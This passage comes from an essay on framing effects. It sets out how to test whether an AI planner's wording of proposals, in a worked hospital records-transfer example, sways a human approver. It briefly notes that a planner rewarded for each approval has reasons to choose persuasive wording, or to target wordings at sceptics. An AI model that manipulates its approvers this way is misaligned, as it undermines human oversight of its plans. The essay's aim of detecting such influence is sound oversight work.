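The evidence is weaker for choices between a sure thing and a gamble. In an unpublished experiment that Sher and McKenzie describe, people read complete descriptions of the disease programmes, chose one, and then described both to a committee. Among those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But nearly everyone described both the good and bad outcomes of the gamble, so the result doesn't explain the standard problem,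 where one wording covers both programmes. McKenzie and colleagues still regarded the question as open in 2025.

This assumes that speakers are trying to be helpful. Leong (2018) found that speakers chose informative wordings when they were cooperating with their listeners. A planner that is rewarded for each approval has other reasons for choosing its words, and a reader who knows this should draw weaker or different conclusions from its wording.

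### Drawing the wording at random

If a coin toss picks the wording, P(A | C) equals P(A | not C). The fraction in Bayes' rule is then 1, so reading either sentence does not change the probability of C. As McKenzie and colleagues note, random assignment makes the wording uninformative in an experiment, regardless of how speakers choose their wording in ordinary life.

But participants usually don't know that a coin flip chose the wording, and may treat it like a normal message. The test depends on what the approver believes, so an observer who wants to rule out inferences about the planner's opinion should draw the wording at random and tell her so. The announcement could be one line at the top of each proposal: "The software picks one of several equivalent descriptions at random." If she believes it, she can't infer the planner's opinion from the wording, and a change in her decision can't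 be a reasonable response to that opinion.

I wouldn't rely on the announcement alone. The people pouring water didn't know that they were interpreting the phrase "half-empty", and someone who draws an inference without noticing may keep drawing it after reading a disclaimer. The basketball experiment suggests also supplying the fact that readers would otherwise guess. If transfers of this size usually leave between 200 and 500 records for staff to type, every wording can include that range. Readers then have less reason to infer what is normal from the planner's wording, though they could still take the wording as a recommendation.

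### Equivalence as the reader understands it

Neither standard so far accounts for how the reader understands the descriptions. She may not realise that two descriptions concern the same plan, or she may take a number to mean something the presenter didn't intend. The philosophical paper *Description invariance* (Fisher, 2023) builds these possibilities into the principle one at a time.

A perfectly rational agent who knows everything evaluates an object the same way under every description. She knows that Cicero and Tully are the same Roman orator, so she can't admire Cicero's speeches more than Tully's.

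Real people often don't know that two descriptions refer to the same thing. A history student might admire Cicero's speeches against Catiline and find Tully's legal defences dull, without ever learning that Cicero and Tully are the same man. His ignorance doesn't make him incoherent, so Fisher's second version makes an exception for people who don't know that the descriptions match. The exception would cover the head of records if she read on Monday about a transfer with 9,700 automatic records, read on Thursday about one with 300 manual records, and thought they were separate projects.

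That exception is too generous. Fisher imagines a customer who has tried on several dresses, the last of them yellow, and doesn't know that the yellow one was made by Givenchy, a prestigious brand. She would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it "the Givenchy one" rather than "the yellow one". Her ignorance doesn't excuse the difference, because she has worn the dress and the label doesn't affect how it fits. In the third version, ignorance excuses a different evaluation only if the person thinks the descriptions might apply to different things, and only if the differences between those things would justify the different evaluation.

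The fourth version adds that the descriptions must be equivalent *as the person interprets them* when making the evaluation. Fisher's main reason is that people may read numbers as minimums. "The player made 40% of his shots" could mean that he made at least 40%, and "missed 60%" that he missed at least 60%. Someone who reads the sentences this way should prefer the player who "made 40%", since he may have made more, to the player who "missed 60%", since he can't have made more than 40%.

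The two sentences about patient records would not be equivalent under the same reading. If "300 records must be re-entered by hand" means at least 300, staff might have to re-enter anywhere from 300 to all 10,000. If "9,700 records transfer automatically" means at least 9,700, they would have to re-enter at most 300. A manager worried about overtime would be right to prefer the second description.

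David Mandel tested this explanation in 2014 with a version of the disease problem set in a war zone, where 600 people were at risk. After participants chose, he asked them what the number in the sure option meant. Sixty-four percent took it to mean "at least" that many, and the framing effect appeared only among people who read it that way. Mandel also predicted that the effect would disappear if the sure option read "exactly 200 people will be saved", and in his own experiment it did.

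Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, however, examined Mandel's argument on the blog Data Colada and concluded that the framing effect survives the word "exactly". Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reported in 2016 that framing effects also survived when they removed the ambiguity. Fisher accepts that "at least" readings cannot fully explain framing effects. McKenzie and colleagues add that framing effects also occur when the options are sums of money, where that reading isn't plausible. *Rationalising Framing Effects* argues on philosophical grounds that people should read a number as a minimum only if that is what it means in the sentence, so a common misreading would explain the effect without making it reasonable.

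A test designer can largely avoid this dispute by adding the word "exactly." Without it, an unknown share of approvers would have an excuse for answering inconsistently.

Fisher's fifth and final version deals with information leakage. Two readers can agree that a player made 40% of his shots and still disagree about whether that is good for his league. It is unclear whether being better than average is part of his performance or part of its context, and Fisher avoids the question by adding a second exception. A person may also evaluate the same object differently if she doesn't know that its context is the same under both descriptions, thinks the contexts might differ, and would be justified in responding to the difference. For the head of records, the context could be how many records other hospitals had to type.

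On this final version, the same two sentences can be equivalent for an experienced manager but not for her deputy, so careful wording alone can't guarantee that they are equivalent. Fisher recommends testing for these other explanations before calling a changed answer a violation. Fisher also doubts that readers interpret two wordings side by side as they would interpret each alone, so it is better to check each wording with readers who haven't seen the other.

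### Writing and checking matched wordings

The easiest way to write equivalent descriptions is to stop comparing them with each other and compare each one with a structured record of the plan. The planner or its operator fills in the record first. For the hospital it might look like this, with the staff time invented at ten minutes per record:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Patient records in total | 10,000 |
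| Transferred automatically | exactly 9,700 |
| Re-entered by hand | exactly 300 |
| Who re-enters them | records office staff |
| Staff time | 50 hours |

Complementary figures have to add up to the total, and a description can say "exactly" only if the figure is exact. If the planner can only estimate that between 280 and 320 records will need typing, the matching description must say that between 9,680 and 9,720 will transfer automatically. The two descriptions would not be equivalent if one gave a range and the other a single number.

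Every wording should state every fact in the record or give the reader enough to work it out. Fuller descriptions can shrink framing effects, so a test with complete wordings may understate how much a planner could sway an approver by leaving out a number. But an approver who hasn't received the number has less information about the plan, so a change in her answer could not be attributed to the wording alone.

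A machine can check each wording against the record in both directions. First, a language model checks whether each line of the record follows from the wording. If a line doesn't, the wording has left something out or made it vague. Then the model checks whether each claim in the wording follows from the record. If a claim doesn't, the writer has added something. Ordinary code should do the arithmetic separately. Two wordings that pass in both directions also entail each other, so four wordings need eight checks, while comparing every pair in both directions would take twelve.

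People should repeat the check, because a wording that passes a machine's check can still mislead a manager. Each reader gets one wording and a blank copy of the record to fill in. It also helps to ask, "Could the number be higher than 300?", which shows whether the reader took the number to mean "at least 300". The observer can also borrow the estimators' task from Leong and colleagues and ask how many records a typical transfer of this size leaves for staff to type. If people who read different wordings give clearly different answers, the wordings are not information equivalent for those people, even if the arithmetic is correct.

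*Framing Matters* (2026), by Hwang, Kim and colleagues, shows what an automatic check can do and where it can fail. To test whether language models change their decisions when the same facts appear in a different style, they had other models rewrite about 24,000 scenarios from ethics, medicine, law and everyday duties. Some rewrites emphasised a particular value, such as security, while others stressed short-term or long-term consequences or used more vivid language.

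A language model then scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on whether it preserved the facts. It also scored how visible the new emphasis was, whether the text argued for an option, and whether it read naturally. A rewrite needed at least 3 for preserving the facts. A different model retried those that failed, and Hwang and colleagues discarded any that failed again. Average scores for preserving the facts were between 4.4 and 4.9 for the three types of rewrite. Three human annotators scored a sample to check the judging model. The rank correlation between their scores and the model's (1 would mean the same ranking) was 0.81 for naturalness but only 0.62 for preserving the facts, so the model was least reliable on the criterion that equivalence depends on.

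The pass mark was also lenient, since the judge's instructions allow one or two "peripheral" details to appear or disappear at a score of 3. Even some rewrites with perfect scores seem to have changed the facts. One original scenario describes an action that would sacrifice a child and prevent a disaster. Its rewrite calls the sacrifice the "singular, guaranteed path" to human survival, which rules out any alternative, whereas the original leaves that open. Another original proposes spending money on a community's "immediate needs", which become "enduring needs" in the rewrite. A decision-maker could reasonably respond to either change. Hwang and colleagues found that the models changed their decisions in 28.6% of cases on average, but some of those changes may be responses to new content.

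A test of description invariance should mark each line of the record as pass or fail and reject the wording if any line fails. It should not use an average score, because one altered fact is enough to justify a changed answer.

### Four wordings of the patient-records plan

Here are four candidates, written from the record above.

| Name | Wording | Wording guarantees the record? | Record guarantees the wording? |
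|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic first | Of the 10,000 patient records, exactly 9,700 transfer automatically. Records office staff re-enter the other 300 by hand, which takes 50 hours. | Yes | Yes |
| Manual first | Of the 10,000 patient records, records office staff re-enter exactly 300 by hand, which takes 50 hours. The other 9,700 transfer automatically. | Yes | Yes |
| Almost all | Almost all of the 10,000 patient records transfer automatically. Records office staff re-enter the few that remain by hand, which takes 50 hours. | No | Yes |
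| Savings | The plan saves records office staff from re-entering 9,700 of the 10,000 patient records by hand, because these transfer automatically. They re-enter exactly 300, which takes 50 hours. | Yes | No |

The automatic-first and manual-first wordings count as equivalent. They contain the same facts but differ in which figure comes first and which is left as the remainder. They are logically equivalent because the reader can work out either figure by subtracting the other from the total. They are also information equivalent for a head of records who believes that the software chose between them at random. If she doesn't believe this, she might take the manual-first version as a hint that 300 is a lot.

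The almost-all wording fails because it is too vague. It is true, but it would also be true if staff had to type 200 records or 400. If the head of records approves this version and refuses the manual-first one, she may have imagined fewer records to type.

The figures in the savings wording are correct, so it would pass a check of the numbers alone. But the word "saves" implies that staff would otherwise have to type in all 10,000 records. If that were true, the 9,700 automatic transfers would spare them about 1,600 hours of work, at ten minutes each. Nothing in the record supports that assumption. If the hospital would keep its old system after a refusal, nobody would type anything, and the plan would create 50 hours of work.

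Both failures are easy to fix. Restoring the numbers fixes the "almost all" wording. The savings wording could pass if the hospital has already decided to abandon the old system and would otherwise re-enter every record by hand, but then the record and the other three wordings must include that fact too.

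## Estimating how many people's approval depends on the wording

An observer can test two matched wordings on a group of approvers by showing each person one wording, chosen at random, and asking for a single answer. Showing both wordings to the same head of records is less reliable, because she may recognise the plan the second time and repeat her first answer.

Suppose a health service wants to make the same transfer at 400 hospitals, and the planner sends its proposal to all 400 heads of records. Half get the automatic-first wording, and 130 of those 200 (65%) approve. The other half get the manual-first wording, and 80 of those 200 (40%) approve. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance, so the wording must have affected some people's answers.

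Nobody answered twice, so the log doesn't show whose approval depended on the wording. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025), a theoretical paper on framing in marketing, calls it "highly challenging" to work out whom a tactic affected most without data on individuals. Estimating *how many* people the wording affected is easier. Goldin and Reck, cited earlier on answers that go against the wording, show that the two approval rates are enough to do this if four assumptions hold.

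### Four assumptions

Put in terms of approvals, the assumptions are:

- *Frame separability*: what an approver wants does not depend on the wording she reads. Goldin and Reck give the example of someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season changes what she wants, so it doesn't count as a frame. A wording that gave the head of records new information about the plan wouldn't count either.
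- *Frame exogeneity*: the wording an approver receives is unrelated to how she would answer either one. A planner that sent the favourable sentence to known sceptics would break this assumption.
- *The consistency principle*: a consistent approver, who would give the same answer under both wordings, wants the plan if that answer is yes and doesn't want it if the answer is no.
- *Frame monotonicity*, as before: nobody would approve the plan in the manual-first wording and refuse it in the automatic-first one.

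The test's designer can ensure frame exogeneity by assigning the descriptions at random, and can make frame separability much more likely to hold by writing them carefully. The consistency principle and frame monotonicity are claims about how people behave, so the designer can't make them true.

Economists normally assume that everyone prefers what they choose. That can't be right for someone whose answer depends on the wording, since she would have to both want the plan and not want it. The consistency principle therefore applies the assumption only to people whose answers don't depend on the wording.

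### From two approval rates to a consistent share

Call the approval rate Y(1) under the favourable wording and Y(0) under the unfavourable one. Here Y(1) is 65% and Y(0) is 40%.

By monotonicity, the 40% who approved the manual-first wording would have approved the other wording too. Because a random draw decided who read the manual-first wording, about 40% of all 400 people should be willing to approve both.

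Likewise, the share who refused the automatic-first wording, 1 − Y(1) or 35%, is the share who would say no to both. Adding the two groups gives

consistent share = Y(0) + 1 − Y(1) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75

and the share of consistent people who approve is

Y(0) / (Y(0) + 1 − Y(1)) = 0.40 / 0.75 = 53%

The other 25% of the heads of records would approve only the automatic-first wording. That is just the gap between the two approval rates. (The percentages are Goldin and Reck's own. In their invented example, 65% of an internet company's customers let it use their data if they have to opt out, and 40% do if they have to opt in.)

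The calculation so far assumes only exogeneity and monotonicity. The observer uses the consistency principle to infer from "53% of consistent approvers say yes" that "53% of consistent approvers want the plan".

An observer who has only a log of approvals can use the same two numbers to estimate what share of the approvals came from people who would have approved under either wording. That share is 40 of every 65 approvals (62%) under the automatic-first wording and all of them under the manual-first wording.

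The 40% who always approve want the plan, and the 35% who always refuse don't. We can't tell from the data what the remaining 25% want. The share of all heads of records who want the plan therefore lies between the two approval rates, 40% if none of the remaining 25% want it and 65% if all of them do.

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the sure programme in the lives-saved wording and 22% chose it in the other. By the same formulas, the consistent share is 0.22 + 0.28 = 50%, and 22/50, or 44%, of consistent people prefer the sure programme. In the whole group, anywhere from 22% to 72% could prefer it. Of the people who chose it in the lives-saved wording, fewer than a third (22 of every 72) would have chosen it in both. DeKay and colleagues found an average gap of about 26 points across many versions of the task, which would make the consistent share about 74%.

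### When some people react against the wording

Monotonicity is the assumption most likely to fail in the records office. A head of records who has learned to distrust "9,700 records transfer automatically" might refuse the plan when that figure comes first and approve it when the 300 do. The two approval rates don't reveal how many people are like her. Each column below would produce 65% and 40%:

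| Answers | Nobody reacts against the wording | 10% do | 35% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to both wordings | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| No to both wordings | 35% | 25% | 0% |
| Yes only to automatic-first | 25% | 35% | 60% |
| Yes only to manual-first | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| **Consistent share** | 75% | 55% | 5% |
| **Share of consistent people who approve** | 53% | 55% | 100% |

The formula overstates the consistent share because it counts these people twice. Those who read the manual-first wording approve, so they look like people who always say yes, and those who read the automatic-first wording refuse, so they look like people who always say no. If 10% of the group react against the wording, the estimate is 20 points too high. The table stops at 35% because everyone who reacts against the automatic-first wording must be among the 35% who refuse when they read it.

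So at most 75% of people are consistent, and the 25-point gap means that at least 25% are affected by the wording. In the extreme case, half of the group approves each wording and the formula gives a consistent share of 100%, even though every person would flip. An observer who finds no gap can therefore conclude only that equal numbers of people flip in each direction, not that nobody flips.

The 53% is more reliable. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring people who react against the wording can only bias this figure towards 50%. So when the formula gives more than 50%, the true share of consistent people who approve is at least as high as the formula's answer. In the disease problem, the formula gives 44%, so the true share is at most 44%.

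Without monotonicity, the bounds for the whole group are much wider. The share who want the plan is at least Y(0) − (1 − Y(1)), or zero if that is negative, and at most Y(0) + Y(1), or 100% if that sum is over 100%. For the heads of records, the bounds are 5% and 100%, which rule out almost nothing. As the last column of the table shows, only the 5% who approve both wordings have revealed that they want the plan, and nobody has revealed that they don't want it.

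A majority can even oppose a plan that wins under both wordings. Imagine 100 approvers, of whom 45 always say yes, 15 always say no, 25 say yes only to the favourable wording and 15 say yes only to the unfavourable one. The favourable wording gets 70 approvals and the unfavourable one gets 60. If none of the 40 people who flip want the plan, 55 of the 100 don't want it. This couldn't happen with monotonicity, because at least 60 of the 100 would have to want the plan.

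When each person answers only once, we can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If any subgroup, such as heads of records with ten years' experience, approves the favourable wording clearly less often than the unfavourable one, some people in it would approve only the unfavourable wording. Passing this check is only weak evidence for monotonicity, because every subgroup could contain a minority of such people and still approve the favourable wording more often.

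### Why averaging the wordings doesn't cancel them out

In *The analysis of survey data with framing effects* (2018), Goldin and Reck show that when a survey randomises the wording, the average of all the answers generally doesn't measure the group's opinion or anything else useful. If half the group sees each wording, people whose answer depends on the wording say yes half the time, whatever they want, so they pull the average towards 50%.

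Goldin and Reck point out that counting only consistent voters, who would vote the same way under either wording, could change the result of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds of the vote, and 80% of voters would support it in one wording and 50% in the other. If officials print each wording on half of the ballots, the proposal gets 65% and fails. Assuming monotonicity, meaning that the wording sways voters in only one direction, 50% of voters would support the proposal in both wordings and 20% would oppose it in both. It therefore has the support of 50/(50 + 20), or 71%, of consistent voters, which is enough to pass. Goldin and Reck suggest that this may be the best result to use in such a case, but the losing side could fairly object that it leaves out 30% of the electorate.

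Because Bloem and Rahman found framing effects in a survey experiment, they recommend mixing the framing of statements when a survey combines answers about attitudes. Mixing prevents one wording from deciding the whole result. The observer can get that benefit and avoid the pull towards 50% by recording who read which wording and calculating the two rates separately. If some people react against the wording, the formula for consistent people is also biased, but less than the pooled average, according to Goldin and Reck's *Framing Effects in Survey Research* (2016), an earlier version of the survey paper.

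The choice hardly matters for the 400 heads of records, since the pooled average is 52.5% and the formula gives 53.3%. The two differ more when opinion is lopsided and many people flip.

### Whether consistent people speak for the rest

Some scholars hold that people whose choices depend on the frame have no preference worth counting. On that view, the 53% figure is enough. Anyone who wants to know about all 400 heads of records also has to account for the quarter whose answers change with the wording, and that quarter may well differ from the rest.

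One reason is that consistency may be a lasting trait that goes with education or experience. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (2008), Peters and Levin found that highly numerate people's choices almost completely followed their separate ratings of each option, while the frame had a large additional effect on the choices of less numerate people. The consistent heads of records could then be mostly people who are good with numbers, and they may also have better-trained staff who can take on the typing.

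Consistency may also depend on how much is at stake. For a head of records whose only typist has just resigned, 50 hours of typing is a serious problem, so she will probably study the proposal and refuse it in any wording. A head of records who mildly welcomes the plan might skim the first line and react to whatever it mentions. If this is typical, opponents are over-represented among consistent people, and the 53% understates how many heads of records want the plan.

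Goldin and Reck propose two corrections. The simpler one compares people who are alike in other respects. Suppose that half of the 400 heads of records have managed a transfer before:

| | Approve automatic-first | Approve manual-first | Consistent | Share of consistent people who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 50% | 40% | 90% | 44% |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 40% | 60% | 67% |
| All | 65% | 40% | 75% | 53% |

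Inexperienced people make up 80% of those who flip but only 40% of those who are consistent. If people who flip want the plan as often as consistent people in the same row, the estimate for the whole group is the average of 44% and 67%, or about 56%, and the estimate for those who flip is 62%. Both estimates depend on this assumption, which could fail if, for example, people in understaffed offices are more opposed to the plan and also read more carefully.

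The other correction uses something that makes people more consistent without changing what they want, which Goldin and Reck call a *decision quality instrument*. Reducing time pressure could work, as could removing a distracting task such as memorising a ten-digit number, since both make people less likely to follow the frame. For example, the health service could give a random half of its approvers five minutes to decide and the rest an hour. Say the approval rates under the two wordings are 65% and 40% for those with five minutes, and 50% and 45% for those with an hour. The extra time raises the consistent share from 75% to 95%, and the share who always approve from 40% to 45%. So of the 20% who became consistent, a quarter (5 out of 20) want the plan, compared with 53% of those who were consistent even in a hurry. The bounds for the whole group also narrow, from 40–65% to 45–50%.

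The instrument in that invented example is strong. If the extra time made only 3% of people consistent, the estimate of what those people want would be very imprecise.

### A pension plan as a worked case

Goldin and Reck tried their methods on 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. New employees originally had to sign up for the firm's pension plan, but from April 1998 the firm enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. Defaults differ from wordings, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Participation was 49.1% among people hired in the year before the change and 85.9% among those hired in the year after.

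These employees were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so exogeneity depends on how similar the groups were. Goldin and Reck judge them similar, although 37% of the later group were under 30, compared with 31% of the earlier one. Participation rose in every combination of income, age, sex and ethnicity, as monotonicity requires. Under the formulas, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred to join.

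How much this reveals about all the employees depends on what else the observer is willing to assume:

| Assumption | Share of all employees who prefer to join |
|---|---|
| Some people may react against the default | 35.0% to 100% |
| Nobody reacts against the default | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, consistent employees are at least as keen to join as the rest | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Or, employees alike in income, age, sex and race are equally keen, whether consistent or not | 75.0% |
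| Or, employees follow the default when they have little to gain by overriding it | 69.2% |

The third row has some support, because groups with more consistent employees also had more who preferred to join. Employees who earned over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those who earned under $20,000, and the consistent employees in the higher-earning group were also keener to join than those in the lower-earning group. The estimates in the last two rows, 70.9% and 56.1%, both imply that employees who followed the default were less keen than the others, but they differ on how much less.

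The consistency principle is harder to check, because present bias could lead someone to refuse a pension under either default and later regret it. Goldin and Reck found indirect evidence for it. Employees could keep the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years, and in the groups least likely to stay that long, consistent employees were also least likely to want to join. That looks more like a sensible response to circumstances than a shared mistake. An observer of approvals could look for a similar outside fact, such as whether offices with fewer typists are the ones that consistently refuse.

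### How many approvers a test needs

Small tests will often miss a real gap. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% level, which means that the test detects a gap of the expected size four times out of five and raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no gap. The standard approximation for the number of people who should read each wording is

n = 7.85 × [Y(1)(1 − Y(1)) + Y(0)(1 − Y(0))] / (Y(1) − Y(0))²

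where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and level. Detecting 65% against 40% takes about 59 people per wording. Detecting 55% against 45% takes about 390, and a gap of five points around the middle takes nearly 1,600.

A test large enough to detect a gap can still be too small to measure the consistent share well. The formulas for the margins of error are in Goldin and Reck's *Online Appendix* (2018). With 59 people per wording and approval rates of 65% and 40%, the 95% confidence interval for the consistent share runs from 58% to 92%. With 200 per wording, it runs from 66% to 84%, and the interval for the share of consistent people who approve runs from 47% to 60%. Because that last interval includes 50%, even 400 people are too few to establish that most consistent people approve of the plan. These intervals account only for chance, and if monotonicity fails, the true consistent share could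 be far below them.

Adding more wordings without adding more people means fewer people see each one. The appendix handles the additional wordings by ranking them, so that anyone who approves the plan in one wording would also approve it in every more favourable one. Only the most and least favourable wordings are then needed, because anyone who would answer those two the same way would also answer the ones in between that way. The designer should choose the two extremes before seeing the results. If she picks the wordings with the highest and lowest approval rates afterwards, chance differences between the groups will make the gap look wider than it is.

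## Testing a single approver over many plans

An observer who relies on one head of records can't compare groups of people, so the test has to use many plans instead. Suppose the planner moves records one clinic or archive at a time, and she rules on hundreds of these small transfers. Each plan has an automatic-first and a manual-first wording, written from its own record. The observer shows her 200 plans twice, once in each wording, and gets these (invented) results:

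| | Yes to manual-first | No to manual-first |
|---|---|---|
| **Yes to automatic-first** | 90 | 40 |
| **No to automatic-first** | 20 | 50 |

Her answers differ on 60 of the 200 plans, so her flip rate is 30%. The wording may not account for all of these flips, because people sometimes change their answers even when the description stays the same. She might read a proposal carefully the first time and skim it a month later, or the plan might be so borderline that she could go either way.

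In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch reports that 31 students rated on a ten-point scale whether they would pay cash or use a card at a petrol station. The final prices were the same in both versions of the question, but one described a 5-cent surcharge for cards and the other a 5-cent discount for cash. The average ratings hardly differed (3.0 and 3.2), but 23% of the students gave the two versions different ratings. Some of them may have reacted to the wording in opposite directions, and others may just have circled a 3 the first time and a 4 the second. The flip rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

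### Subtracting the changes that would happen anyway

The remedy is to measure *retest disagreement*, which is how often she answers differently when she reads the same plan twice in the same wording. The observer takes another 200 plans and shows her each one twice, using the automatic-first wording for half the plans and the manual-first wording for the other half. Suppose she changes her answer on 24 plans, or 12%.

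For any one plan, let p be the probability that she approves it in the automatic-first wording and q the probability that she approves it in the manual-first wording. If her two answers are independent, she contradicts herself across wordings with probability

D = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

When she reads the automatic-first wording twice, she contradicts herself with probability 2p(1 − p), and for the manual-first wording the figure is 2q(1 − q). The average of the two is

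R = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting one from the other leaves

D − R = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

If she approves a plan 90% of the time in one wording and 60% in the other, D is 42% and R is 33%. Most of her changes on that plan would have happened even if the wording had stayed the same. The remaining 9 points are the square of the 0.3 difference between her two approval rates.

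The subtraction also works for averages over many plans. For the head of records, 30% minus 12% is 18 points, or 0.18, which is the average of (p − q)² over her plans. Its square root, about 0.42, is the root-mean-square shift in her approval probability.

Squaring gives large shifts extra weight, so that figure may not match the shift on a typical plan. The average size of the shift, ignoring its direction, must lie between D − R and D, here between 18 and 30 points. Two different kinds of approver would produce her results. For one, changing the wording always flips her answer on 18% of plans and has no effect on the rest, though she wavers on some of them. The other always gives the same answer on half of her plans, whatever the wording, and on the other half her approval rate shifts by 60 points, from 40% to 100%. The observer would need many readings of each plan to tell them apart.

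The counts also measure how reliable her approvals are. She approved 130 plans in the automatic-first wording and 90 of those in the manual-first wording too, so she repeated 69% of her approvals when the wording changed. If 12% of her answers change when she is retested on the automatic-first wording, she repeats about 91% of her approvals when the wording stays the same.

### The margin of error with 200 plans

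With 200 plans in each part of the test, the standard error of the 18 points is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.040

or 4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 26 points, which corresponds to a root-mean-square shift between 0.32 and 0.51. The observer can be confident that the wording affects her, but not about how much.

This takes 400 plans and 800 readings, or forty working days at twenty proposals a day. If she reads only 200 plans, 100 in each part, the standard error rises to 5.6 points and the interval runs from 7 to 29. When the true effect is small, the subtraction will sometimes give a negative number by chance, even though the true value cannot be negative. The observer should report negative results unchanged, because rounding them up to zero would make approvers look worse over a series of tests than they are.

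### What memory does to the two readings

The derivation assumes that her second answer doesn't depend on her first, which may be false if she remembers the first. If she recognises half of the plans and repeats her earlier answers, both disagreement rates halve, to 15% and 6%. The difference between them falls from 18 points to 9, and the estimated shift falls from 0.42 to 0.30.

Memory can also make wording appear to have an effect when it has none, since an approver is probably more likely to recognise a proposal when every word is the same. Suppose wording doesn't influence her, and she would change 20% of her answers on a second reading if she didn't remember the first. If she repeats her earlier answer from memory on half of the identical proposals but only a fifth of the reworded ones, the observer sees 10% disagreement on retest and 16% across wordings. The 6-point difference looks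 like a root-mean-square shift of 0.24.

Longer gaps between readings make memory less of a problem, but they give her more time to change her mind for good reasons. Her typist may resign in the meantime. The design can deal with this if the gap is the same for both kinds of pair and if half of the reworded plans start with each wording. Write p₁ and q₁ for her approval probabilities at the first reading and p₂ and q₂ at the second. The average disagreement rates are then

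across wordings: (p₁ + p₂ + q₁ + q₂)/2 − p₁q₂ − q₁p₂

on retest: (p₁ + p₂ + q₁ + q₂)/2 − p₁p₂ − q₁q₂

and the difference between them is (p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂). If she became stricter about every plan after the typist left but never responded to the wording, both brackets are zero and so is the estimate. If the observer had run the retests an hour apart and the reworded pairs a month apart, her new strictness would have passed for a framing effect.

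A reasonable schedule would put several weeks between the two readings and fill them with other plans, so that she doesn't see the same clinic twice in a batch. The filler plans should vary in ways that matter to her, or they will all seem alike and she will answer by habit. Software can draw the order and the wording at random for each plan. It should mix the retests in with the reworded pairs, because a batch of only repeats would show her that she is being tested.

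### Experiments that showed people both wordings

Psychologists have often tried to hide the connection between two wordings. According to *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within‐Subject Designs* (Aczel, Szollosi and Bago, 2018), they assume that people who discover the purpose of such a test will override their first reaction and make their answers agree.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, went to some trouble over it. They gave 292 students both wordings of the disease problem about 50 minutes apart, with unrelated tasks in between and the order drawn at random. They also renamed the programmes, so that "A" and "B" became "Omega" and "Gamma". Seventy-two per cent of the students chose the same programme both times. Of the 28% who didn't, three-quarters changed in the direction that prospect theory predicts and a quarter went the other way.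 LeBoeuf and Shafir note that these proportions resemble the ones that Frisch reported in 1993 and Stanovich and West in 1998. (Frisch's earlier experiment has a much higher figure, 65%, but her students answered on a ten-point scale, where moving one point counts as a change.)

In a second problem, the students voted for one of two candidates with different economic policies. The policies stayed the same, but a different candidate represented the status quo in each version, so this was not a pure change of wording. 38% of students were inconsistent, and 43% of those changed against the prediction. This nearly even split looks a lot like noise, but LeBoeuf and Shafir didn't give anyone the same version twice, so there is no retest rate to subtract.

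In *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, Lambdin and Shaffer (2009) gave 89 students both wordings of the disease problem, one after the other. When the wording described lives saved, 62% chose the sure programme, compared with 34% when it described lives lost. Counting only the first answer each student gave, the figures were 76% and 27%.

That contrast is worth taking further. Each student read one wording first and the other second, so the overall gap between wordings is the average of the gap on first answers and the gap on second answers. The last column below follows by subtraction, in percentage points:

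| Experiment | Gap on first answers | Gap on all answers | Gap on second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambdin and Shaffer, disease | 49 | 28 | 8 |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, disease | 32 | 14 | −4 |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, candidates | 16 | 5 | −5 |

By the second reading, the framing effect had almost disappeared, even though the students did 50 minutes of other work in between. The simplest explanation is that some students repeated their earlier answers. If a share m of them did, the second gap should be (1 − 2m) times the first, because a repeated answer was a response to the *other* wording and so shifts the gap in the opposite direction. The three rows imply that between two-fifths and two-thirds of second answers were repeats. The samples are too small for precise figures, and some students may instead have considered both descriptions together. Either way, the second answers were not independent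 of the first.

Lambdin and Shaffer draw a more relaxed conclusion, since the majority choice still reversed between wordings when they counted both answers from everyone. They also asked 72 other students to guess what each experiment was testing. Under lenient marking, 32% guessed correctly for the disease problem, and 7% and 3% for two other classic problems. So most people don't see through such designs. But students who recognise the problem can repeat their earlier answer without guessing the hypothesis, which is a concern for an observer who wants to measure one person's flips.

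An observer can run this check on the head of records. If the gap between wordings is 10 points on her first readings and close to zero on her second, she is carrying answers over from the first, and the observer should leave more time between readings. Her first readings are usable whatever she remembers, but they show only the average shift, not how it varies from plan to plan.

LeBoeuf and Shafir also measured *need for cognition*, a questionnaire score for how much someone enjoys thinking hard. In the disease problem, 79% of high scorers were consistent across the two wordings, against 65% of low scorers. But on first answers alone, the wording affected both groups equally, so the high scorers had apparently recognized the problem the second time. Asking people to justify their choices didn't reduce the effect of wording either, in a separate experiment with 365 students and seven problems,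 each shown in one wording only. A thoughtful approver could likewise pass a repeated test by recognizing the plan, and still be influenced by the planner's wording when she sees a plan only once.

### Splitting the variation in her answers

The figures so far mix the average effect of the wording with effects that differ between plans. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, separates the two. Typically, several examiners mark several essays, and the method estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from the essays, from strict or lenient examiners, from examiners who favour particular essays, and from everything else. To test an approver, we can treat the plans as essays and the wordings as examiners.

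Count a yes as 1 and a no as 0. The head of records approves 65% of plans in the automatic-first wording and 55% in the manual-first wording, or 60% overall, so the variance of her answers is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It divides as follows:

| Source | How to calculate it | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Half of the retest disagreement | 0.06 | 25% |
| Wording, on average | (difference in approval rates)² / 4 | 0.0025 | 1% |
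| Wording and plan together | (D − R) / 4, minus the line above | 0.0425 | 18% |
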